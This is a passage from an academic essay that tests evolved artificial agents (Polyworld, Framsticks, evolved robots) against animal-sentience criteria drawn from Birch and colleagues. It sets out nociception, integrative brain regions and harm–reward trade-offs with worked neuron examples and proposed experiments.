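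A broken stick in Framsticks is the closest thing to a wound. It has a location on the body and can impair movement. But a creature might crawl faster after losing a trailing stick, so the tester should measure its performance before and after the break.

Death is unambiguous damage, but a dead agent can't respond to it. Damage could also mean a loss of reproductive success, since selection acts on reproductive success and this explains why evolved agents avoid anything at all. But no agent can sense how many offspring it will have, and what raises that number depends on the rules of the run. Yaeger has run Polyworld with the complexity of an agent's neural network as the score that decides which agents breed. In those runs, agents with simpler networks have fewer offspring, although a simple network isn't an injury.

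A workable rule is to count a loss as damage if it brings the agent closer to death or impairs what it can do, and if it isn't just what the agent's own behaviour normally uses up. Bites, poison and broken sticks are damage by this rule, while hunger, fatigue and giving birth are not. Reproductive success still serves as a check, because selection can't have favoured a response to a kind of damage that never reduces the number of offspring.

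### Nociceptors and fuel gauges

Nociceptors have a high threshold, so they fire only when a stimulus is intense, prolonged or repeated. Birch and colleagues note that some don't fire until chemicals from damaged tissue have sensitised them.

Some of the best evidence for squid comes from a 2013 experiment by Crook and colleagues, which Birch's team reviewed. Crook's team pressed filaments against a squid's fin and found neurons that fired only when the filament damaged the tissue. A crush injury made these neurons more sensitive, and a local anaesthetic suppressed that effect.

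A tester could present Polyworld's health-energy input with a similar series of mild and severe losses, but the design already determines the result. The input reports how much health energy the agent has left, and it has no threshold, since it reports a level of 0.79 as readily as one of 0.20. It can't indicate where an injury occurred, because the body is undivided, and it falls with hunger as well as attack. Unlike a nociceptor, which is quiet in a healthy animal and fires when something injures it, the input is highest in a healthy agent and approaches zero as the agent dies.

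Polyworld agents therefore have no nociceptors, so the verdict on criterion 1 is "shown absent". An agent's network might still extract from the gauge some of the information a nociceptor would have provided.

### Telling a bite from a slow decline

Suppose two agents each have a health-energy reading of 0.80. An attacker takes 0.30 from one of them in a single time-step. The other finds no food and loses 0.002 per step, so it reaches the same reading of 0.50 after 150 steps.

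To distinguish the bite from the hunger, the network needs an earlier reading as well as the current one. Polyworld does not let a neuron connect to itself, so one neuron can't store the reading alone. But a signal takes one time-step to cross each connection, so a route with one extra neuron in it delivers the reading a step late. Let the late reading excite a detector neuron and the more recent one inhibit it, each with a weight of 8, the maximum in the Legacy runs. With a bias of −1, the detector's output is

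*y* = *f*(8 × [*h*(earlier) − *h*(later)] − 1)

where *h* is the health-energy reading and *f* is the logistic curve. (This assumes that the neurons on the way pass the readings on unchanged. Real ones would distort them, and evolution would have to find weights that compensate.)

While health-energy is steady, the output is *f*(−1) = 0.27. During the slow decline, the sum is 8 × 0.002 − 1 = −0.984, and the output is still 0.27. The bite raises the sum to 8 × 0.30 − 1 = 1.4 and the output to 0.80. One step later, the two readings match again and the output returns to 0.27. If the detector excites the neuron for speed, the agent will make a short dash after a bite but not when it is only hungry.

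The detector has something like a threshold, since a weak bite that takes 0.02 raises its output only to 0.30. It still does not indicate where the damage occurred, and it also responds to births. When a parent gives 37.5% of its health-energy to its offspring, its own health-energy falls from 0.80 to 0.50 in one step, just as it would from a bite. The network would need another signal from its mating neuron to cancel this false alarm.

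No published analysis appears to have looked for such a circuit. Williams measured how well a neuron's last ten states predict its next one, found very small values, and concluded that these agents need little memory because they mostly react to what is in front of them. But this measure would miss a delay circuit because Williams fed the networks new random inputs at every step, and the past states of a neuron that only passes on those inputs do not predict its next state. The result makes long memories unlikely but does not rule out a one-step delay.

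The answer is clearer for the grid-world agents of Bejjani and colleagues. Their networks have no memory, so they cannot compare one health reading with another.

### Touch sensors and proximity sensors

A Framsticks touch receptor is closer to a nociceptor because its signal comes from a known stick. The receptor has no high threshold, but the next neuron can supply one if it has a strongly negative bias, which keeps it almost silent until the pressure is high.

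To find out whether high pressure means harm, the tester has to press on the stick with increasing force until it breaks. If it breaks at a force of 10 units, a neuron that becomes active at 8 signals threatened damage, while one that becomes active at 1 signals contact. A creature with the first kind of neuron would meet criterion 1 in function, though the threshold would be in the neuron that receives the receptor's signal rather than in the receptor itself. Nobody appears to have tested a creature this way, so the general verdict is "untested". The verdict is "shown absent" for the two swimmers that Adamatzky bred, because their only receptor was for balance.

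A wheeled robot's proximity sensors respond before contact, so they can warn of a collision. But at a given distance, the reading is the same whether the robot is about to tap a wall or hit it at full speed. The usual experiments don't represent damage, so none of the robot's inputs can be noxious, and criterion 1 is undefined.

### Running from an attacker

Yaeger reported that some agents in the early Polyworld runs evolved to speed away when attacked and others evolved to fight back. A clip in *Polyworld Movies*, on Yaeger's website, shows an agent ignoring a neighbour that doesn't attack it and then running from one that does.

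The agent in the clip looks as if it is responding to injury, but it may have responded to the colour red, to a low health-energy reading, or to a sudden fall in that reading. An attacker turns red, so the two neighbours may have differed in colour as well as in what they did. Yaeger also observed a simpler behaviour, in which agents sped up in response to visual stimuli. If the agent responded to a low reading, hunger would make it run as well. Only a response to the sudden fall would resemble the detection of an injury.

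Input clamping can separate these explanations. The tester copies the agent, including its connection weights, and replaces one or more of its inputs with chosen values while the rest of the simulation runs normally. Holding the health-energy input at 0.80 hides the energy loss from the network, although the agent still loses the energy and can die. Holding the red visual inputs at their values from before the attack hides the attacker's change of colour. All copies should receive the same sequence of random input values, and the tester should switch off Hebbian learning so that the weights stay the same.

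| Test | If red triggers flight | If a low reading triggers flight | If a sudden fall triggers flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red visible, reading held at 0.80 | Flees | No flight | No flight |
| Red hidden, reading drops to 0.50 in one step | No flight | Flees and keeps going | Short dash |
| Red hidden, reading drifts down to 0.50 over 150 steps | No flight | Speeds up gradually | No flight |

An agent might also flee only when it sees the color red and its reading falls at the same time. It would then flee from a normal attack but not in any of the three tests.

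Recordings of ordinary runs would provide an easier check. Agents have a limited field of view, so some attacks must come from outside it. If agents bitten from behind also speed up, the sight of red can't fully explain why agents speed up when bitten.

The choice of population also matters. In Williams's Legacy runs, evolution favoured mating and worked against fighting, which uses more energy than any other action. It also made the agents weak, and the gene for strength lost more of its variety than any other gene. An agent from late in one of these runs may descend from many generations that were seldom bitten, so a tester should count the attacks in a run before looking for an evolved response to them.

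### The dervishes

Yaeger also built a world like a table top, with open edges. An agent that crossed an edge died instantly, and the program removed it. The population that evolved there, which Yaeger named the dervishes, turned in constant circles. This kept them away from the edges but still brought them into contact with food and mates. Yaeger recalled that the run lasted about 1,000 generations.

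Geometry alone can explain why circling agents survive. An agent that moves forward 1 unit and turns 10 degrees per step completes a circle about 11.5 units across in 36 steps, so if it starts 12 units from the nearest edge, it never reaches the edge. An agent that runs straight ahead from the same place dies on the twelfth or thirteenth step.

Agents that reached the edge died before their networks could respond, so no surviving dervish had sensed this harm. Selection removed the genomes that made agents run straight. Yaeger points out that the dervishes' behaviour would have worked without vision, so they may not have detected the edge in advance either. A tester could check this by holding all the visual inputs constant. If the agents kept circling as before, they would be avoiding the edge without detecting it. Successful avoidance, even of a fatal harm, is therefore no evidence for criterion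 1 unless the tester can also find the signal that triggers it.

### An integrative region in 200 neurons

Criterion 2 requires brain regions that can combine information from different senses. Birch and colleagues had anatomical and behavioural evidence for this in octopuses. The vertical lobe contains about 25 million of the central brain's 40 million cells, and the system it belongs to receives signals from the eyes, arms, mouth and mantle. Octopuses can also combine what an arm feels with what they see to find their way through a maze.

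The largest Polyworld networks of 1994 had about 200 neurons, fewer than the roundworm, which one philosopher has argued fails this criterion. Their red, green and blue inputs all belonged to vision, and their random input carried no information about the world, so they could integrate information across senses only by combining vision with the input from the single health-energy neuron.

If any neuron that receives signals from two senses counted as a region, the criterion would be too easy to meet. The neuron for speed would meet it as soon as both red vision and health-energy connected to it. Requiring the combined effect to exceed the sum of the separate effects wouldn't make the test much harder. Suppose a neuron has a bias of −3, and the sight of red and a sudden loss of health-energy each add 2 to its input. Its output is 0.05 with neither signal, 0.27 with one and 0.73 with both.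 Each signal alone raises the output by 0.22, while both together raise it by 0.68. That is more than the sum of 0.44, but the excess comes entirely from the shape of the logistic curve.

A more reasonable candidate for an integrative region is one of Polyworld's internal groups, which can contain up to 32 neurons. To qualify, the group should receive signals from both vision and health-energy and influence more than one action. The tester should then fix the group's neurons at their average activity. If the agent still responds to red and to a loss of health-energy separately, but no longer has a distinct response to the two together, the group was combining the two signals.

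The founders of the Legacy runs fail this test because they have no internal neurons. No one has tested criterion 2 on their evolved descendants or on the 1994 agents. Adamatzky's swimmers fail because they have only one sense. The grid-world agents and many wheeled robots have several senses, so a tester could adapt the same experiment to them.

### Measurements of neural complexity

Researchers have measured integration in Polyworld networks, although they were studying evolution and not sentience. Their measure, neural complexity, is high when the parts of a network behave differently from one another but still share information. The simplified version that Williams used is

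*C* = (1/*n*) × [*H*(all) − Σᵢ *H*(*i* | rest)]

Here *n* is the number of neurons, and *H*(all) is the entropy of the whole network, which measures how varied and unpredictable its activity is. *H*(*i* | rest) is the unpredictability that remains in neuron *i* when the activity of all the others is known. (The full version averages over every possible subset of neurons, and a network of 200 has about 10⁶⁰ of them.)

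For example, a network might have three neurons that are each either on or off. If they switch at random and independently, the total entropy is 3 bits and none of it is shared, so *C* = (3 − 3)/3 = 0. If all three always do the same thing, the total is 1 bit, all of it shared, and *C* = 1/3. If the first two switch at random and independently, and the third is on only when they differ, the total is 2 bits. Any two neurons determine the third, so all of the entropy is shared and *C* = 2/3. Of these three networks, *C* is highest for the one in which a neuron combines information from the other two.

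Yaeger and Olaf Sporns found in 2006 that this kind of complexity rose as Polyworld populations evolved. The rise could have happened without natural selection, since the first agents were so simple that almost any random change would make them more complex. *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, which Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns presented in 2008 and published in 2011, compared each normal run with a partner run in which natural selection was switched off. For each birth in the normal run, the program mated two randomly chosen agents in the partner run, and for each death it killed one there at random.

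In ten such pairs of runs, each 30,000 steps long, complexity grew faster with selection for about the first 4,000 steps, while the agents were evolving to survive, and then levelled off. The randomly bred populations became more complex than the others at around step 7,000 and remained so to the end, even though their agents never behaved usefully. Yaeger's team concluded that selection favoured complexity until the agents were good enough at surviving, and then favoured stability.

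When Yaeger bred agents for complexity, their complexity scores rose to roughly three times the level in the normal runs. The agents mostly turned in tight circles and largely ignored food. Yaeger suggested that the turning raised the scores by producing varied but related visual inputs.

Williams repeated the comparison with ten new pairs of runs and a better method. About 13% of the agents had lived for fewer steps than they had neurons, too few to calculate complexity reliably. Williams therefore took each network out of the simulation and fed it 1,000 steps of random input, so that the agent's surroundings could no longer affect its score. The new scores correlated strongly with scores from the old method (*r* = 0.85), and selection again increased complexity early on. In a further set of runs, complexity was higher in worlds where food was harder to find, and higher still where some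 of the food was poisonous.

These experiments are good evidence that selection can produce networks whose parts share information, but they only weakly support criterion 2. A network can score highly because its visual neurons interact with one another, even if the health-energy neuron connects to nothing. The score describes the whole network, so it doesn't identify a particular region. And since random breeding eventually produced more complexity than selection did, a high score doesn't show that the agent uses the integration.

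Williams also measured how much information a typical neuron received from its inputs. This amount rose for about the first thousand steps of a run and then declined, faster with selection than without it. Williams attributed this to different parts of the networks becoming specialised. A tester who used this measure of integration would conclude that evolution had reduced integration.

Edlund and colleagues (2011) and Albantakis and colleagues (2014) studied integrated information in evolved agents. Integrated information measures how much more a network affects its own future as a whole than its parts would separately. In the theory of consciousness that the measure comes from, a network without loops always scores zero, however many senses it combines. The grid-world agents' networks have no loops, but the agents can use a compass together with readings of their own water and biomass to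 decide which way to walk. They could therefore pass a test of criterion 2 while scoring zero for integrated information.

According to *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025), studies of how complex network structure evolves, including those by Edlund's team and by Yaeger and Sporns, have typically constrained network size. They can show how evolution arranges a small network, but not whether a large integrating region would evolve without that constraint.

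### Following the signal inward

Criterion 3 requires a pathway from the nociceptors to the integrative regions. In octopuses and squid, researchers have recorded injury signals in the nerves that lead to the brain. Birch and colleagues rated their confidence as high, one level below the top, because nobody had directly shown that these signals reach the vertical lobe.

In Polyworld, a tester can check the wiring diagram for a route from the health-energy input to a candidate group. Selection seems to make such routes shorter on average. In *Evolutionary Selection of Network Structure and Function*, Yaeger et al. (2010) asked how selection would shape wiring that had no physical constraints. Williams later found that selection produced tighter local clusters and shorter paths across the whole network.

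However, a route on the diagram may carry almost no signal. The standard logistic curve has a maximum slope of 0.25, so a drop of 0.30 in health-energy passing through a connection of weight 1 changes the next neuron's output by at most 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075. After a second such connection, the change is at most 0.019. With weights near the maximum of 8, the signal could cross both connections with little loss.

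The tester should therefore run two identical copies of the network with the same inputs, except that health-energy drops in only one of them. Subtracting one copy's activity from the other's, neuron by neuron, shows which neurons the signal reaches. If it reaches the neuron that controls speed but not the group that combines the senses, the agent has a reflex and fails criterion 3.

Williams used a similar method to study how stable the networks were, changing a copy's activity by about one part in a million and measuring how much of the difference remained one step later. In typical networks from the runs with selection, less than half remained. A disturbance that halves at every step falls to about 3% after five steps. These were tiny changes in networks that were receiving no input, so the effect of a real bite might last longer, especially since the health-energy reading stays low until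 the agent eats. But a brief signal like the bite detector's would probably fade within a few steps.

Because Polyworld agents have no nociceptors, even a strong signal from health-energy to an integrating group would not strictly satisfy criterion 3. It would satisfy a looser version that accepts any noxious signal, but no one has tested the agents for it. Framsticks creatures with touch receptors are also untested. They could pass the strict version if the tester first found a touch signal that becomes strong only near the breaking point. Criterion 3, like criterion 1, is undefined for a robot that nothing can damage.

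## Testing whether agents weigh harm against reward

Criterion 5 requires an agent to accept harm when the reward is good enough and refuse when it isn't. An agent whose damage signal drives its speed doesn't meet this requirement, because it will flee from every attacker, however much food it leaves behind. Evolved agents constantly face conflicts between harm and reward, since food often lies near something that can hurt them, but facing these conflicts doesn't prove that they weigh one against the other.

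Natural selection, rather than the individual animal, can balance harm against reward. *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (Brown and Birch, 2025) gives the example of parasitoid wasps, which lay their eggs in caterpillars or aphids and must decide when to leave one patch of hosts for another. Some species seem to follow a fixed rule that sets the chance of leaving by how many hosts the wasp has met. Selection tuned the rule over many generations, so it strikes a good balance on average without the wasp having to compare anything. The circling of Yaeger's dervishes is the same sort of compromise, between finding food and avoiding a fall off the edge. In a motivational trade-off, by contrast, the animal itself weighs things it is currently motivated to get or avoid.

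### Hermit crabs under shock

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and hardly ever leave one unless another is available. In 2009, Appel and Elwood used this reluctance to measure how strong a shock a crab would tolerate before leaving its shell. They housed some crabs in flat periwinkle shells and others in grey top shells, which crabs like less. Then they shocked the crabs inside their shells, starting at a low voltage and raising it every two seconds. On average, crabs left the top shells at 14.99 volts and the periwinkle shells at 17.7 volts (Elwood 2025, *Changing priorities about protective shelters*). The kind of shell didn't affect their first visible reaction, so the better shell doesn't seem to have dulled their detection of the shock.

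*Trade-offs between predator avoidance and electric shock avoidance in hermit crabs* (2016) raised the cost of leaving in another way, by adding the smell of a predator to the water. The shocks rose by one volt every ten seconds, up to 25 volts. In plain water 95% of the crabs left their shells, and with a harmless smell 80% did, but with the predator's smell only 41% did. The crabs that left did so at similar voltages in all three groups. (A crab still in its shell at 25 volts has no recorded limit, so the smell may have raised the limits of the crabs that stayed.)

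A weaker series of ten 8-volt shocks drove far fewer crabs out of their shells. Twenty seconds after the last shock, the experimenters offered the crabs that had stayed a new shell of the same species. The shocked crabs approached it sooner than unshocked crabs, probed it less and were more likely to move in. A further experiment found similar changes a day later. Elwood argues that a reflex would not alter a crab's priorities for so long. If an evolved agent showed a lasting change, a tester would first have to rule out that it came from a slow neuron, like the one that keeps a robot backing away for seconds after a bump.

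Shore crabs provide the best design to copy, because the experimenters varied the shock and the light separately. In *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*, crabs could stay in a lit tank or enter a dark shelter, where some of them received a shock of 6 or 12 volts. The light was either dim (180 lux) or bright (2,060 lux). In the later trials, fewer crabs went in if they had received the 12-volt shock, and more went in if the light was bright. They chose before any new shock arrived, so they must have used a memory of earlier ones. Only six of the crabs given 12 volts left the shelter, too few to show whether the light affected leaving.

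### Bumblebees at hot feeders

In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) gave each bee four feeders, two marked with one colour and two with another. One pair always held 40% sugar solution. The other pair held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the bee's group. Each bee foraged with all the feeders at room temperature, then with the pair that always held 40% heated to 55 °C.

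When all four feeders held 40% sugar water, the bees took half their meals from the first pair before it was heated and 30% afterwards. The weaker the sugar water in the unheated feeders, the more the bees used the heated ones. They also seem to have decided before they landed. A bee has to taste unscented sugar water to tell how strong it is, yet the average number of landings without feeding fell from 2.45 on the first trip to 1.09 on the last. In a separate experiment with only ten bees, the team removed the heat and the sugar for the final test, and the bees still chose in much the same pattern.

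Jenny Read and Vivek Nityananda dispute the result. Their critique, *Motivational trade-offs as evidence for sentience in bees*, uses a signal detection model, in which an animal acts when a noisy internal signal passes a threshold. A trade-off with a fixed exchange rate between heat and sugar could come from a very simple rule. They accept that a statistical interaction, in which the amount of sugar changes how much heat deters the bees, would be harder to explain this way. The 2022 paper reported an interaction, but Read and Nityananda reanalysed the data and found no support for the paper's conclusions.

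The original team answered in *Reassessment confirms motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumble bees*. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the statistical model should let individual bees differ in how strongly they react to heat. The team's model does, and it gives the interaction a *P*-value of 0.033 (corrected from 0.039), or 0.037 with the nine excluded bees put back. Read and Nityananda (2026) stood by their criticism in *Revised models still do not show evidence for motivational trade-offs modulating nociception*. The evidence that bees will tolerate heat to get sugar therefore looks fairly solid, but the interaction, the result that would rule out a simple rule, is still in dispute.

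### When one reflex blocks another

Birch and colleagues exclude cases like the sea anemone's, in which a second stimulus only blocks a reflex. An agent might withdraw whenever its damage reading exceeds 0.3, but never when it smells food. This agent accepts harm for food, but it doesn't weigh one against the other, since it would accept even a fatal injury for a crumb. A tester who tried only one level of damage and one amount of food would wrongly think it had passed.

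If an animal weighs harm against reward, it should accept more harm each time the reward improves. In the 1980s and 1990s, Michel Cabanac and colleagues looked for this pattern in rats. In one experiment that Brown and Birch describe, thirsty rats had to cross a tunnel to reach a sweetened drink. Each increase in the tunnel's temperature or the drink's sweetness made them drink a little more. The results formed a smooth surface, from which the experimenters could predict how much a rat would drink at a combination of temperature and sweetness they had not tried. Much earlier studies of electric shock and eating had found a cruder pattern, in which one motive stopped affecting behavior once the other passed a certain level.

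Cabanac concluded that rats convert cold and sweetness into a common currency of pleasant and unpleasant experience, and keep drinking as long as the total is positive. Other mechanisms could produce the same trade-offs, and Brown has questioned whether pain works as a currency at all. Someone who has just stubbed a toe can't easily compare the pain with being late for an appointment, because severe pain takes over attention. On this view, creatures that feel nothing might produce the smoothest trade-off curves, and a creature in pain might weigh harm against reward badly once the harm becomes severe.

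### Evolved agents with competing needs

The homing robot is probably the best-known evolved agent that had to balance one need against another. Floreano and Mondada, in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (1996), evolved a recurrent network on a physical robot, without human intervention, until the robot could find its battery charger and return to it periodically. The network developed an internal map that nobody had designed, and the robot chose its route according to its location and remaining energy. It traded time spent elsewhere against a recharge. A low battery is equivalent to hunger, not injury, so the robot had no noxious signal and the experiment can't count towards criterion 5. It does show that evolution can produce an agent that switches from one need to another at a sensible moment.

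In 1998, Anil Seth evolved simulated agents that had two needs to balance and traps to avoid. Traps can test whether an agent weighs harm against reward only if the injuries they cause vary in severity. If a trap kills on contact, no reward is worth touching it, so an agent does best by always avoiding it and doesn't need to weigh anything.

Williams's poison runs in Polyworld contained both food and poison, and populations evolved to avoid the poison, which was red. Each item was either harmful or nourishing, though, so an agent could have done well with two separate rules (approach green, avoid red). These rules conflict only when food lies behind or beside poison. Williams measured properties of the agents' networks, such as their complexity, and not how much poison a hungry agent would risk for a given amount of food.

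Parisi and Petrosino (2010) added an emotional circuit to the neural networks of their robots. Because such a circuit influences several kinds of behaviour, it could plausibly hold a common scale for comparing harm and reward. But robots might do better with the circuit only because it makes them react faster. A tester would have to disable it and see whether choices that had been consistent with one another became inconsistent.

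In work published in 2024 and 2025, Kanagawa and Doya let evolution shape agents' rewards, including a fear-like response to predators. Each agent inherits a reward function, which turns whatever happens to it into one number, and learns during its life to behave in ways that earn reward. If eating adds 1 and seeing a predator subtracts 2, the two are already on the same scale, and evolution only has to set the size of each number. This is the clearest common currency in any of these agents, but the programmers put it there. Consistent trade-offs would therefore be evidence that the agents had learned well, but would show very little about whether evolution tends to produce a common currency. The sight of a predator does count as a noxious signal, because it indicates threatened damage.

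### An evolved pain signal

*The Evolution of Pain* (Acerbi and Parisi, 2007) came closest to the conflict that criterion 5 describes, because its simulated agents had an input that signalled only damage. Each agent lived for 500 time-steps in a square world with five pieces of food. Its network received the distance and direction of the nearest food, and a third input that changed from 0 to 1 when its body was damaged. Damage occurred at random and lasted 20 steps. An agent gained one point for each piece of food it ate and lost two for each step it moved while damaged. In each generation, the best 20 of the 100 agents had five offspring each.

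After 1,000 generations, the agents stopped moving in 90% of steps with the pain signal, but in only 15% of all steps. (The paper gives the chance of damage as 0.01% per step, but a chance of 0.01, or 1%, fits the other figures much better, since it would leave an agent damaged for roughly 15% of its life.) This behavior came from a single strong negative weight that evolved between the pain input and the neuron for speed. The weight between the pain input and the neuron for turning stayed near zero, because turning carried no penalty for a damaged agent.

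The agents face a conflict between food and injury, but the scoring gives them no trade-off to weigh. Moving while damaged loses two points per step and a piece of food gains only one, so moving can't produce a net gain. The agents also couldn't tell a slight injury from a serious one, or a good meal from a poor one. The evolved behavior looks like one reflex overriding another. The only hint of anything more is that the agents kept moving in 10% of painful steps. If food was unusually close at those moments, its pull may have outweighed the pain signal, but Acerbi and Parisi don't break the figure down by distance.

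In their second simulation, the signal itself evolved. A gene set how much random noise obscured the pain input. Its value started between 0.9 and 1, which made the input nearly useless, but the average fell below 0.1 within about 200 generations. Selection can therefore improve a noxious signal as well as the response to it, which may help in breeding agents that meet criterion 1.

Acerbi and Parisi also suggest a function for the "felt" quality of pain. An organism can't respond to all its inputs at once, so a felt state may be one that gets priority by inhibiting the others. This is almost the reverse of the common-currency theory, because an input that always takes priority doesn't need to be weighed against others on a common scale. Acerbi and Parisi offer this mechanism as a first step towards explaining felt pain, but Birch's team rules it out as evidence of felt pain.

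Their simulation would need only a few changes to become a proper test. The damage input could show severity on a scale from 0 to 1, with a larger penalty per step for worse damage. Food could vary in value, with another input to show that value, and could vanish if not eaten soon, so that an agent that waited to heal might lose it. An agent ten steps from food worth three points would then gain from the trip if it lost less than 0.3 points per step. Selection would favour agents that made the trip only when the food was worth more than the points they would lose on the way.

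### A protocol for software

A tester could run the shore-crab design on agents that already exist. In Polyworld, the tester would place food in front of the agent and an attacker beside the food. The tester would control the attacker and set its fighting activity, which determines both how red it looks and how much damage it does. More food makes a wider band of green in the agent's view. The agent has to be able to perceive both the reward and the threat, because otherwise they can't affect its choice.

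The experiment tests 100 copies of the agent at each combination of five threat levels and five amounts of food, for a total of 2,500 short runs. The copies should start with the same connection weights and have learning switched off, but receive different random inputs. Holding the health-energy reading fixed keeps the copies equally hungry. A second round with a lower reading would test whether hungrier agents accept more danger.

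For each amount of food, the tester finds the switching point, which is the level of threat at which half of the copies give up the food. The switching point stays the same for every amount of food if the agent ignores the reward, and jumps from one level to another if the agent has an on–off override. The rats' smooth surface would lead us to expect switching points that rise steadily with the amount of food. The tester should also check that the food is not just hiding the threat, as Appel and Elwood could by noting each crab's first reaction. In software, this means measuring how strongly the sight of the attacker affects the first neurons it reaches, with and without food in view.

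An agent could show rising switching points by following a separate rule for each pair of stimuli, so the next step is to add a third option. Suppose the agent will face a threat of up to 0.375 for a certain amount of food, and up to 0.625 for a mate. If it values both on one scale, the mate is worth 0.25 more threat than the food. Given a choice between safe food and a guarded mate, the agent should choose the mate until the threat near it reaches 0.25, then switch to the food. The tester can write this prediction down before the test, and separate rules for food and mates would match it only by chance.

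A failure would be harder to interpret. The roundworm *C. elegans* makes inconsistent choices between smells in some situations because it has so few types of smell neuron that their signals interfere with one another. According to Brown and Birch, the researchers stressed that all animals break the same rules of rational choice in many situations. A tester should therefore compare an agent's consistency with that of real animals, not with perfect consistency.

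The last test uses combinations of threat and food that were absent while the agents evolved, so the tester must also control the evolution. For example, the agents could evolve in a world where strong attackers appear only near plentiful food and weak ones only near scraps. They would then face a strong attacker guarding scraps and a weak one guarding plentiful food. An agent that inherited a fixed response to each familiar scene should do badly in both cases. An agent that evaluates threat and food separately should leave the scraps and go for the plentiful food.

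The same design would work in other systems with some preparation. A wheeled robot would need a damage variable, a sensor for it, and a harmful strip of floor between the robot and its charger. The grid-world agents described earlier already have health points and several needs, but the tester would first have to establish whether their attacks injure or kill outright. Framsticks creatures could face an obstacle on the way to food that presses on a stick. Their smell receptor responds to both food and other creatures, so the threat should not be another creature.

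### One neuron with two weights

How complicated does an agent have to be to pass these tests? Consider a single neuron that receives the size of a reward, *r*, and the size of a threat, *h*, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Its output is the chance that the agent goes for the reward:

*y* = *f*(4*r* − 8*h* − 1)

Here *f* is the logistic curve, as before. The reward has a weight of 4, the threat has a weight of −8, and the bias is −1. Working through a grid of values gives these chances:

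| Reward | No threat | Threat 0.125 | Threat 0.25 | Threat 0.375 | Threat 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The switching point is wherever the output is 0.5, which happens when the sum inside the brackets is zero:

*h* = (4*r* − 1) / 8

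Each extra 0.25 of reward therefore offsets another 0.125 of threat, and the 0.50s in the table form a diagonal. A single neuron produces this smooth, constant-rate trade-off.

The neuron also works for combinations of reward and threat that none of its ancestors encountered. For a reward of 0.6 and a threat of 0.3, the sum is 2.4 − 2.4 − 1 = −1, so the chance is 0.27, in line with the rest of the table. Testing new combinations can expose an agent that relies on a fixed response to each scene, but an agent that uses a weighted sum passes automatically.

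Adding a third option is slightly harder. If a mate is another input with a weight of 6, as in the example above, the agent will face a threat of up to (6 − 1)/8 = 0.625 to reach it, against 0.375 for a full portion of food. The two rewards are on a common scale because the neuron adds them in the same sum. To choose between food on the left and a mate on the right, the network needs one such neuron for each side and some way of comparing them. The two neurons must also have matching weights, which evolution is not guaranteed to produce. The network would still need only perhaps half a dozen neurons.

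The interaction that the bee researchers are arguing about is the one result that the single neuron can't produce. Raising the threat from 0 to 0.25 lowers the chance by 0.22 when the reward is 1 (from 0.95 to 0.73) and by 0.46 when the reward is 0.5 (from 0.73 to 0.27), but this difference comes from the shape of the logistic curve. Converting each chance *y* into its log-odds, ln[*y*/(1 − *y*)], undoes the curve and recovers the sum inside the brackets. Raising the threat lowers the log-odds by exactly 2 in both cases, so there is no interaction on that scale.

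A second neuron is enough to create an interaction between threat and reward. Suppose its output is *z* = *f*(8*h* − 8*r*), so that it becomes active when the threat is large compared with the reward, and it inhibits the first neuron with a weight of −4. The same increase in threat now lowers the log-odds by 2.0 when the reward is 1 and by 3.5 when the reward is 0.25. The same data from a bee would count against the simple additive rule, but this agent needs only two neurons to produce them.

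The founders of Williams's Legacy runs, which have hand-set connections and no internal neurons, are not much different from this single neuron. They might well produce a reasonably good trade-off curve before any evolution, so a similar curve in their descendants need not have evolved.

### Whether the test is too easy

Birch's team distinguishes weighing harm against reward from inhibiting a reflex. The distinction is clear enough for a sea anemone, but it almost vanishes in an artificial neuron, where inhibition is a negative weighted input that the neuron adds to the others. The size of the weights determines whether the result looks like an override or a trade-off. An agent with a weight of −8 trades off threat against reward, while one with a weight of −80 would refuse any reward at the slightest threat. It would be odd to treat a mutation from −80 to −8 as evidence of sentience.

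The crab's circuit might also be simple. Appel and Elwood measured when crabs left their shells but didn't examine how the crabs' nervous systems reached the decision. If behaviour is good enough evidence for a crab, a tester can't dismiss the same behaviour in an agent just because the tester can inspect the agent's wiring.

Experiments on roundworms have already tested this reply. A roundworm will cross a barrier of copper or fructose, both harmful to it, to reach a smell that usually signals food. It crosses more readily when the smell is stronger, when the barrier is weaker or when it hasn't eaten for a few hours. Brown and Birch report that in some of these choices, as in the constructed example, two sensory neurons send signals to a third neuron, which acts on their weighted sum. They think the worm's trade-offs have none of the features that would make them evidence of feeling, though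 they do not conclude that it feels nothing.

The neurogeneticist Björn Brembs goes further, arguing that the worm's supposed trade-off reduces to a single inhibitory synapse once biologists know the circuit, and that other behavioural criteria may be explained away similarly as neuroscience advances. But that would make the animals with the best-studied brains look the least sentient, which is a poor basis for ranking them.

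Brown and Birch prefer to tighten the criterion. They list seven mechanisms that could produce a trade-off, of which four involve feeling and three do not. The single neuron and the wasp's fixed rule are both among the three that do not. They think a trade-off is better evidence if the animal draws on several senses or on memory, and if it ties its evaluation to a representation of things around it. They also look for a fast, centralised way of deciding that takes over as the stimulus becomes more intense, which would answer the objection that pain disrupts careful comparison. In an agent, this would appear as an exchange rate that changes when the threat is severe.

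Crabs do better than the constructed neuron by this standard, even though their circuits are still poorly understood. A hermit crab takes account of a shell's size, weight, fit and colour, and of which predators are nearby. A shell that protects against predators that crush shells is not the best protection against those that peel them open. No single set of weights could produce these choices, because the value of a feature depends on the predator. A small network could still produce them, but the range of things the crab combines makes a three-neuron explanation much less likely.

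It therefore seems fair to count criterion 5 as met in an evolved agent only if the agent passes the behavioural tests and its wiring shows more than two inputs competing directly. The evaluation should pass through a group of neurons that combines several sources of information and affects more than one action. If a biologist found that the crab's decision took only three neurons, the crab's result should also count as weaker evidence.

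Nobody appears to have run these tests on an evolved agent, so the verdict is "untested" for Polyworld, the grid-world agents and Framsticks creatures that can sense both food and pressure. It is also "untested" for Acerbi and Parisi's agents, although their scoring did not favor agents that weigh harm against reward. The verdict for Adamatzky's two swimmers is "shown absent" because they can sense neither food nor injury. The criterion is undefined for the homing robot and other wheeled robots that nothing can damage.

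## Testing whether agents learn from harm

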